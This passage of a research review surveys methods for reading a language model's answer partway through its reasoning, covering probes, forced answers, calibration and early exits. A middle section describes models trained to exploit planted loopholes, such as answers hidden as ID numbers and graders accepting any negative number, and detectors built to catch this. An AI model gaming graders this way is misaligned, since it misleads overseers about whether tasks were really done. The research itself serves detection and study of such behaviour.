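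Reasoning mostly strengthened a preference the model already had. It raised the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of the questions but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 72% of the time and the right answer only 4% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

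A third of the answers still changed, partly because of sampling noise. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, only 30% to 66% of free answers matched the most common free answer to the same question, depending on the temperature.

The agreement may arise because the prompts also contained news articles, and a model that can find the answer in its prompt will probably give it with or without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't.

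Probes can also detect such early answers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks, telling the models to think step by step. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning began. To get a direction, they averaged the activations separately for training questions the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no", then subtracted one average from the other. They scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activation and that direction.

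The table averages their results over the five models. The AUC measures how well the score separates questions the model went on to answer "yes" from those it went on to answer "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
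| Judging statements about sports | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the models had to work out the answer. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probe could usually predict the answer before the reasoning began. Reasoning may therefore help even when the answer is predictable in advance.

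*MicroLens* (2026) gives an even more direct example, using a lens, a tool that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. When the model was asked for the capital of the country where a landmark stands, the lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia" or anything else.

### Looking for the moment of commitment

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a correct forced answer stays correct at every later point in the trace, to distinguish a commitment from an answer that is merely available. This test requires the rest of the trace.

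Datta and colleagues locate the decision at the last change in the forced answer. This point is less clear in some models than in the small Qwen model they focus on. With gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, the forced answer to numerical problems changed an average of 13 times per trace, or 2.4 times after they discarded brief changes. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

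Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for a jump in probability instead. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and recorded the probability of the most likely next token. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

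The rise was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the benchmark, the rise came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in the Gemma model's traces and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize difficulty.

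Their choice of traces makes this better evidence about reasoning than the early MMLU-Redux readings. They dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so recall can't account for the rise. They also dropped traces in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 overall, so every remaining trace contains a substantial rise, though not necessarily one that comes mostly in a single sentence.

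They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces to see which part of the reasoning affected the answer. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%. They describe the text after the boundary as "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

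The comparison is biased towards that conclusion. When the researchers tested the later text, the model could still see the whole undamaged calculation. When they tested the earlier text, they removed everything after the boundary, including any later check that might have repaired the damage. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted text is "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

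### What agreement between two readouts proves

Some probes agree with forced answers because they were trained on them. The probe of Datta and colleagues learns to predict whether the current forced answer matches the last one in the trace. The probe of Scalena and colleagues also learns from labels based on forced answers, as do the probes in *Drop the Act* (2026), which reach an AUC of 0.924 to 0.991. These scores show that activations can predict a forced answer, but they are not an independent check on it. If the answer prefix regularly draws out the wrong answer, the probe will learn to predict that wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues note this risk.

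A probe trained on final answers, like that of Boppana and colleagues, avoids this problem, but both readouts can still reflect the model's prior for the question, the answer it would favor without any reasoning. Suppose that 70% of questions are easy and 30% are hard. On easy questions, each of two readouts matches the model's final answer 95% of the time, and on hard ones each picks one of four options at random. Even if their errors are independent, the readouts agree on 71% of all questions. On the hard questions they agree 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

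A better test compares reasoning traces for the same question that end differently, because a readout that reflects only the question would be the same for each trace. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether an answer will be right. Ignoring question difficulty made the probes look about three times as informative as they were. On a logic task, the probes kept some of their signal when the question was held fixed.

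In the same work, a language model trained to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the probe. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a model had to keep track of which files were locked. Probes recovered this from its activations with 0.79 accuracy, and a simpler reader, a classifier based on word counts in the transcript, reached 0.77. Boppana and colleagues compared a trained probe with an untrained and deliberately cautious monitor, so some of the gap they found may come from training rather than from access to the model's internals.

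Other results favor internal probes. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that before a model reasoned, probes did only slightly better than a classifier of the prompt, but afterwards they did much better. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time and found 107 cases in which the forecast changed but the reasoning text didn't noticeably. In 78.5% of these cases, a probe trained to predict correctness shifted in the same direction as the forecast.

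A probe may also pick up the option the model is about to mention instead of its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a separate probe for each. They took readings just before the model first named a wrong option, on traces that later reached the right answer. On an artificial reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next option 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. Shortly before the model wrote its final answer, the probe's accuracy for that answer rose from near chance to 85.7% within 16 tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found confident readings of the final answer mostly near the end of the reasoning.

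The order reversed when Han and colleagues used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than solving the question. The two experiments used different tasks, models, probes and positions, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

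A forced readout could have the same weakness, because when the prefix forces an answer, the model may give extra probability to an option it was about to name. If so, a forced answer and a single-token probe might agree on C only because C was the next option the model was going to review.

### Changing the activations

Changing a model's activations can show whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Cox and colleagues added their "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, the model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer didn't follow from it.

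Steering goes beyond prediction and comes closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief affect what the model does. However, the researchers also changed the activations at the answer itself, so they may have pushed the model towards a word without changing any earlier belief. They suggest that the direction represents a general idea, such as "impossible", that determines the answer in context. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer.

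Han and colleagues got a different result in an experiment they call exploratory. They replaced the activation just before one option's name with the activation from before another option's name. The model named the other option next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The information a probe could read at that point strongly affected the next few words but had almost no effect on the final answer.

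Boppana and colleagues also compared the probe's confidence with R1's undisturbed behavior. In traces where that confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a new insight 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in other traces. A real belief should have this effect, since a model that is sure of its answer has less reason to change course, but easy questions would also produce both high confidence and few changes of course. Within a trace, these events didn't consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

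### Early exits that work in practice

Several probes work well as early-exit signals, which don't need to identify a model's belief to be useful. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once their probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of the accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, it saved 61% and 26% of the tokens on the two benchmarks while keeping 95% and 98% of the accuracy, respectively.

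Datta and colleagues' probe saved about 500 tokens per question with Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than two points. A single probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. However, they compared their probe only with stopping at random, and a probe might beat that partly by picking up on how long the trace is so far.

Scalena and colleagues compared their probe with a stricter baseline, cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, and the probe still did better. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the probe kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five "final answer" signals in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On logic puzzles, the same probe, without further training, lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

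In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer that appears partway through a trace is correct, which is closer to the information an exit rule requires. Stopping when the probe assigned a high probability of correctness used 24% fewer tokens without lowering accuracy. But a probe trained on grade-school mathematics was only slightly better than chance on logic problems, with an AUC of 0.56.

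Rules that stop a model's reasoning after a single confident reading still lose accuracy on hard mathematics. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), such a rule was right 44% of the time on four sets of competition problems, compared with 55% for full reasoning. That loss is a reason to let a model continue even when it seems sure. Boppana and colleagues point out that further reasoning can be rational for a confident model if accuracy is all that matters.

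## Tests in which the source of the answer is known

A probe and a forced-answer readout can both predict a model's answer without showing where it came from. Some researchers therefore supply the source themselves by putting the answer in the prompt, leaving a flaw in the grading, or adding false evidence. They then check whether readings taken along the reasoning trace reveal that source.

### Loopholes planted in training

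Wang and colleagues, who developed the shortcut detector TRACE, used two kinds of loophole. The first was a solution placed in the prompt. In mathematics it was disguised as an ID number, and in programming it was given in full, with an instruction to admit to cheating if the model used it. The second was a flaw in the grader, which accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the word "else" in programming.

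For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same problems without the loophole. They then gave both models the same prompts and kept only the responses that earned the reward. A response from the first model counted as a hack if it failed once the researchers closed the loophole, either by putting a wrong answer in the prompt or by using a correct grader.

A model's TRACE score is higher the earlier its forced answers earn the reward. The first model's score rose sharply once the model began to exploit the ID numbers, while the second model's score stayed flat. Trace length changed in much the same way in both models, so length alone would not have exposed the hack. In one example, the prompt begins with the number 24 and asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The trace first reaches a different number and then appears to correct it to 24, but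 forced answers were already earning the reward early in the trace.

With the flawed grader, a high score is evidence of the hack, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer. The trained model put a minus sign in front of its forced answers from the beginning, which was enough to earn the reward. The curve would have been just as high if its answers had been −3, −17 and −22 at successive cut points.

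Wang and colleagues also present TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare the clusters, and the model identified the ID numbers. However, they had told the model in the prompt that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". The clusters are useful, but this test doesn't show that the method can find a loophole nobody has described.

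### Which probability to follow

TRACE needs a grader and several sampled answers at each cut point. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that is easier to obtain. They tested an open hint that a "Stanford professor" favors a particular answer, the disguised ID number, and a grader that accepted any multiple of five. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the flawed grader but failed without it.

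They took a reading after each reasoning step and computed the area under the resulting curve. For their own measure, DACS, they closed the reasoning, opened the answer field and computed the entropy of the next token. They counted low entropy early in the trace as premature commitment. The table gives each measure's AUC for distinguishing shortcut responses from ordinary ones, on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

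| Reading | Open hint | ID number | Flawed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the reference answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Model's probability that it will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Next-token entropy (DACS) | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The likelihood of the reference answer was the best signal for the ID number, but with the flawed grader it ranked the responses almost exactly backwards. This happened because a shortcut response under the flawed grader is wrong by definition and an ordinary one is right, so the reference answer is usually more probable in the ordinary response. A readout that follows only the reference answer can't detect early confidence in a different answer.

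The models' judgments of their own reasoning were mostly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models understate their confidence when they take shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the prompts asked the model to assess its partial reasoning, and shortcut responses tend to come from problems the model can't solve. A low rating may therefore be a fair assessment of poor reasoning.

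DACS did better with the two loopholes that the model had learned to exploit in training than with the open hint, which appeared only at test time. DACS also did worse on programming problems, with AUCs from 0.637 to 0.774.

Across three small models, DACS performed about as well as TRACE on mathematics and better on programming, and was about 15 times faster. Small differences in these results deserve little weight because, for Qwen2.5-3B, the paper reports identical mathematics figures for two different measures, TRACE and agreement among sampled answers. It also gives two values for DACS with the flawed grader, 0.904 and 0.928.

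The F1 scores for the open hint are weaker than they look, because a detector that flagged every response would score 0.667 if half of the responses were shortcuts. GPT-4o reading the traces scored 0.641, TRACE scored 0.658 and DACS scored 0.732.

### False evidence and false answers in medical questions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, planted wrong answers, whereas the planted answer in the loophole experiments was usually correct. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, either a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the wrong option was correct.

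A planted answer, stated without evidence, misled both models more often than false evidence did. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose the wrong option 73% of the time after a planted answer, 63% after false evidence and 12% when the researchers added nothing. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49%, 21% and 5%.

To find out where in a trace the influence builds up, the researchers selected 40 DeepSeek traces, 20 for each kind of planted sentence. All ended in the planted option without mentioning the planted sentence. The researchers cut each trace every four sentences. For each cut, they added the preceding part of the trace to the original question, without the planted sentence, and let the model finish its reasoning 30 times.

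This test measures free continuations rather than forced answers. Because the new prompt lacks the misleading sentence, any increase in the planted option's probability must come from the text of the trace. That probability reached one half at a median of 35% of the way through the trace for false evidence and 72% for planted answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad take this to suggest that false evidence shapes the reasoning earlier, while a planted answer affects it closer to the conclusion.

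The researchers acknowledge that the experiment has no matched control, since they didn't run the same analysis on comparable traces written without a misleading sentence. Traces on hard questions may normally favor no option until near the end, so the 72% figure could partly reflect that pattern. The 40 traces are also unusual, because the DeepSeek model mentioned the planted sentence in most of its traces.

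A late rise in this experiment doesn't mean the model chose its answer late. With the planted answer still in the prompt, the model might give that answer if forced to stop after the first sentence, even though the continuation curve would stay low until the text itself began to favor the planted option. Taking both measurements on the same traces would show how much of the influence comes directly from the prompt and how much has passed into the reasoning.

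The study also shows how much answers can vary by chance. The DeepSeek model first answered 444 questions correctly without a misleading sentence in the prompt. When it was given the same prompts again, 20.5% of its answers were wrong. Researchers who compare only one answer with a hint and one without it will therefore sometimes label random variation as a shortcut.

### One curve, several causes

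An early rise has several innocent explanations. The question may be easy, as many in MMLU-Redux are, or the model may have memorized the answer or guessed from the options. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their traces when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they could guess among the listed answers.

Long traces can also raise the score, because TRACE places its cuts at percentages of the trace's length. Suppose a model always works out the answer after 300 tokens, however long the trace is. If it stops at 400 tokens, the curve rises at 75% and the area under it is about 0.25. If it keeps checking its answer until 1,500 tokens, the curve rises at 20% and the area is about 0.80.

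A gradual rise doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which a planted cue changed the model's answer. In smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probability of the cued answer often rose during the reasoning, whether or not the trace mentioned the cue. The researchers had expected a flat curve when the trace didn't mention the cue, since the model should have favored the cued answer from the start.

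In reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, the probability was high from the start even when the trace acknowledged the cue. The shape of the curve therefore depended more on the kind of model than on whether the trace acknowledged the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues similarly that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even if that reasoning never mentions it.

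### Tests of the early-answering metric

Many researchers use early answering to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *CASE* (2026), for instance, treats a model's inability to answer early as a sign that its answer depends on the full reasoning. Such a metric needs testing on cases where the real reason for the answer is known.

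*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created cases with a known source by changing the facts a model relies on. For example, one version of a model might treat Rihanna as a researcher and another might treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first version but not for the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher.

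The table shows how often early answering did so. Early answering measured how much the model's prediction changed when its explanation was cut short. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Completing analogies | 0.501 | 0.300 |
| Counting objects | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.490 | 0.465 |

Only one of the eight results was clearly better than chance, and it depended on how the researchers changed the facts. In the main experiment they stated the new facts in the prompt, but when they edited Qwen's weights instead, its score for checking facts fell from 0.752 to 0.484. None of the other metrics they tested beat chance on every task with both models.

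They suggest that cutting off an explanation can leave an incomplete or meaningless sentence, so the prediction may change simply because the input is strange. A more basic problem is that the metric measures whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, but a model that already knows the fact stated in a faithful explanation may not need to read it.

These results are weaker evidence about reasoning traces because the main tests used short synthetic explanations instead of the model's own reasoning. The researchers' check also suggested that their edits often failed in the analogy task.

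A version of the metric that recorded only whether the answer changed did far worse, scoring 0.014 to 0.082 for Qwen. Ties probably explain most of this, because the two explanations often had the same effect on the answer and a tie counted as a failure. Probabilities can separate such cases.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgment as the standard, with two experts labeling more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Early answering had an average F1 score of 41 out of 100 for finding unfaithful traces across the four models and four sets of questions, compared with 32 for random guessing and 62 for a language model that judged the whole trace. But the experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, so their labels don't establish what caused an answer. The labels also favor the language model judge, because it reads the same text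 the experts read.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Researchers can distinguish between explanations for an early correct answer by changing the suspected source of the answer and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The table lists the forced-answer results expected in clear-cut cases.

| Cause of the early answer | Hint removed | Wrong hint substituted | Hint removed and numbers changed |
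|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Right answer, early | Right answer, early | New right answer, early |
| Memorized answer | Right answer, early | Right answer, early | Old answer early, or new answer late |
| Planted hint | Right answer late, or a wrong answer | Hinted answer, early | Right answer late, or a wrong answer |

Removing the hint tests whether the model needed it, and substituting a wrong hint tests whether the model follows it. The two tests can give different results, because a model may follow a wrong hint on a question it could have answered correctly without one. GPT-5.4 answered 78% of the medical questions correctly without a misleading sentence and 44% with a planted wrong answer. Wang and colleagues regard the wrong hint as the stricter test, but it could label a response as a hack even when the model could have solved the problem. Using both tests would avoid this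 mistake. The experimenter can rule out guessing from the options by asking the same question without listing them.

Each condition needs several samples because answers vary by chance. Linzmayer and Elhadad sampled each question ten times with the misleading sentence and ten times without it. They took their 40 traces only from questions on which the sentence raised the planted option's estimated rate by more than 20 percentage points.

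The experimenter can also exclude easy questions in advance. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, chose three puzzle tasks on which Qwen3-4B scored at most 18% without reasoning and at least 92.5% with it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write reasoning for answers that the prompt had already given it. Their score compares *p*, the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, with *p*₀, the probability without any reasoning:

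necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀)

The score is 0 when the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 as the probability of the answer without reasoning falls to 0. As expected, the score fell during training for the model that received the answers. But the prompt used to measure *p*₀ also stated the correct answer, so a high *p*₀ may only show that the model can copy it. The formula is also misleading when both probabilities are near 1. If *p* is 0.9999 and *p*₀ is 0.99, the score is 0.98, although the model is almost certain of its answer without reasoning.

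To judge whether a rise is unusually early, we need a normal curve to compare it with. The best control is a model trained without the loophole and tested on the same prompts, as in the TRACE experiments. Such a model is rarely available outside experiments, so TRACE takes its threshold from the model before training. If that model already exploits hints, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss some hacks. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems believed to be free of loopholes. They also propose comparing the model's scores on clean problems before and after training, to measure how much of a higher score comes from longer traces.

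## Calibration and coherence studies

When a forced-answer readout gives B a probability of 0.80, anyone who wants to stop the model there needs to know whether such answers are right about 80% of the time. Calibration studies test this by comparing a model's probabilities with the reference answers. They can't establish whether the number is the model's belief, because a number can predict correctness without reflecting anything the model believes, and a model can hold an overconfident belief.

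### Four measures

Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *n* answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with *n*ⱼ answers in bin *j*:

ECE = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ / *n*) × |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

The Brier score and log loss grade each answer separately, and lower is better:

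Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *c*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *c*ᵢ)]

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They differ mainly in the penalty for confident mistakes. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases its Brier score only from 0.98 to 1.00 but doubles its log loss from 4.6 to 9.2.

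AUROC, the AUC of earlier sections, measures only how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. Ties count as half.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. One readout assigns a probability of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one, while another assigns 0.60 to all ten.

| Readout | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
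| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The readout with varying confidence ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.95 would keep all the right answers and reject all the wrong ones. But its average confidence is 95%, far above the accuracy of 60%. The constant readout is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Someone who knew the model's overall score could produce it without running the model on these questions, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a number measures the model's belief.

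### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to answer letters when the question had the right format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

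In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why pretrained models are well calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering those probabilities could reduce its training loss, so if the correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. Training that rewards something other than predicting text removes this pressure toward calibration.

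This explanation requires only that the model match frequencies in its data, not that it believe anything. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. If they are right, some of the best-calibrated models have no beliefs.

Post-training can also make answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat model's answers varied more from one paraphrase of a question to another. The base model was already well calibrated on individual wordings, and using several paraphrases helped little.

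*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined answer-letter probabilities in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, measuring them in the reasoning models only after a full trace. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out and were mostly calibrated at least as well as the base models.

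The researchers suggest that R1 and Qwen3 benefit from weighing several options in their traces, but they couldn't test this without access to the companies' training methods. They also warn that ECE can hide the problem. A model that gives 0.95 to every answer and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers.

### Finished and unfinished reasoning

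Carlon and colleagues scored the probabilities directly, using the same readout they had checked against written answers. They let gpt-oss finish its reasoning at low or medium effort, then compared the result with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length, when it was nearly always unfinished. They made eight comparisons, covering two models, two benchmarks and two lower effort settings.

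Their scores cover all the options. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors over the options, so it can't exceed 2. The table shows three of the eight comparisons.

| Comparison | Log loss, finished | Log loss, high effort cut short | Brier, finished | Brier, high effort cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond, low effort | 5.73 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
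| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond, low effort | 8.87 | 3.35 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro, medium effort | 5.62 | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The finished reasoning had the better Brier score in seven of the eight comparisons, and five of those seven differences were statistically significant. But the unfinished high-effort reasoning had the better log loss in all eight, and all those differences were significant.

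The scores conflict because a minority of the answers were extremely wrong. Depending on the comparison, the correct option had a probability below one in ten thousand in 21% to 36% of the finished answers, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the unfinished ones. Each such error adds at least 9.2 to total log loss but at most 2 to total Brier score. In the first row of the table, these errors made up 36% of the finished answers and account for at least 3.3 of the average log loss of 5.73. The median log loss of the finished answers was zero to three decimal places, so the typical answer was right and almost certain.

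These numbers are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right. Giving each of the four GPQA options 25% would have a log loss of only 1.39. But they are excellent reports of the model's answer, since this kind of readout nearly always matches the written answer once the reasoning is complete. By then the trace usually contains a conclusion, and the model is almost certain to repeat it. A readout can therefore be badly calibrated and still accurately report the answer the model would give if stopped now. It could also be faithfully reporting a belief, because an overconfident belief would be just as badly calibrated. The scores can't show whether the model is really that certain or is only copying its own conclusion.

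Probabilities taken from unfinished reasoning can also be overconfident. After 512 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, when nearly all its traces were still running, Qwen3-14B's top option was right about 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Yet the probabilities from its unfinished traces had a log loss of 3.02 and a Brier score of 0.92, both worse than the 1.39 and 0.75 that come from giving every option equal probability. So although Müller and colleagues found Qwen3 well calibrated after full traces, it may not be well calibrated partway through one.

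Researchers could use the same measures to test how well a readout predicts the model's final answer. They would set *y*ᵢ to 1 when the finished trace ends in the answer the readout favored, whether or not that answer is correct. A readout could do well on this test and badly on ordinary calibration, or the reverse.

### What temperature scaling repairs

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax:

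*q*(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ / *T*) / Σᵦ exp(*z*ᵦ / *T*)

A value of *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. Researchers choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions correctly 90% of the time when the readout gives its answer odds of 81 to 1, and 75% of the time when the odds are 9 to 1. These odds correspond to probabilities of 0.988 and 0.90, which are both too high. Setting *T* = 2 replaces the odds with their square roots, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so this single constant corrects both probabilities, to 0.90 and 0.75.

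Temperature scaling works only if the overconfidence has this regular form. In the earlier example with ten answers, again assuming two options per question, the best temperature is about 3.4, which lowers the readings from 0.99 and 0.90 to 0.79 and 0.65. Log loss falls from 0.93 to 0.57, but ECE rises slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39. Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so with two options it can't push a wrong top answer below 0.50. A more flexible correction could map 0.90 to nearly zero, because the original readings separate right answers from wrong ones.

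A correction based only on the readings cannot separate answers that have the same reading. If a model gives 0.999 to every top answer on two-option questions, any temperature turns all of them into the same new number. Müller and colleagues make this point about models whose probabilities have collapsed onto one letter. However, readings close to 1 can still differ usefully, for instance if right answers get 0.99999 and wrong ones 0.999. AUROC would show this difference, but a plot with ten wide bins would put both groups in the same bin.

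A temperature that works at the end of a trace may also fail in the middle. In the first row of the table on finished and unfinished reasoning, the finished answers were extremely overconfident, while the unfinished ones had almost the same log loss as assigning equal probability to every option. One temperature is unlikely to suit both, so a readout curve may need a different one at each stage.

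Scaling also changes what the number means. In the example with two options, a model whose unscaled reading for B is 0.90 will answer B 90% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. The scaled value of 0.75 is a better estimate of the chance that B is right but a worse estimate of how often the model will answer B. The improvement came from the reference answers, which only the experimenter had.

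### Scoring a whole trace

Some methods aim only to rank answers, so they can do without calibration. *STEP* takes a forced-answer readout after every line of a model's reasoning and follows the probability *q*ᵢ of the answer the model eventually gives. The simplest score is the average of these probabilities. Another version gives later steps more weight:

score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = e^(*βi*/*n*)

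Here *n* is the number of steps, and a larger *β* puts more weight on the end of the trace. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers with two ordinary chat models that reasoned step by step.

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token probabilities over the whole response | 0.533 | 0.586 | 0.494 | 0.483 |
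| Share of steps at which the final answer leads | 0.706 | 0.648 | 0.775 | 0.845 |
| Average probability of the final answer | 0.752 | 0.780 | 0.821 | 0.888 |
| Average weighted towards later steps | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.823 | 0.892 |

It clearly helps to use the probabilities instead of recording only which answer leads. It is less clear how much the earlier steps add, because the baselines don't include the probability of the answer letter at the end of the trace. The weighted score stopped improving at a *β* of about 5 to 10. In a trace with six steps and a *β* of 10, the last step has 81% of the weight, so a single late readout might do almost as well.

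The paper reports no calibration measure. It notes that models tend to be nearly certain at the last steps whether they are right or wrong. Its AUROC compares answers to different questions, so part of the score may reflect question difficulty.

Predicting a correct answer also differs from recognizing sound reasoning. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in confidence during reasoning and found that many responses with correct final answers contained reasoning errors.

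### Resampling instead of forcing

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut a finished trace at 75% of its length, let the model write a new ending and check whether it reaches the same answer. This amounts to taking one sample from the free-continuation distribution instead of forcing an answer. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, and the models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones.

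With a single new ending, the initial answer either returns or doesn't, so the AUROC follows directly from the two rates:

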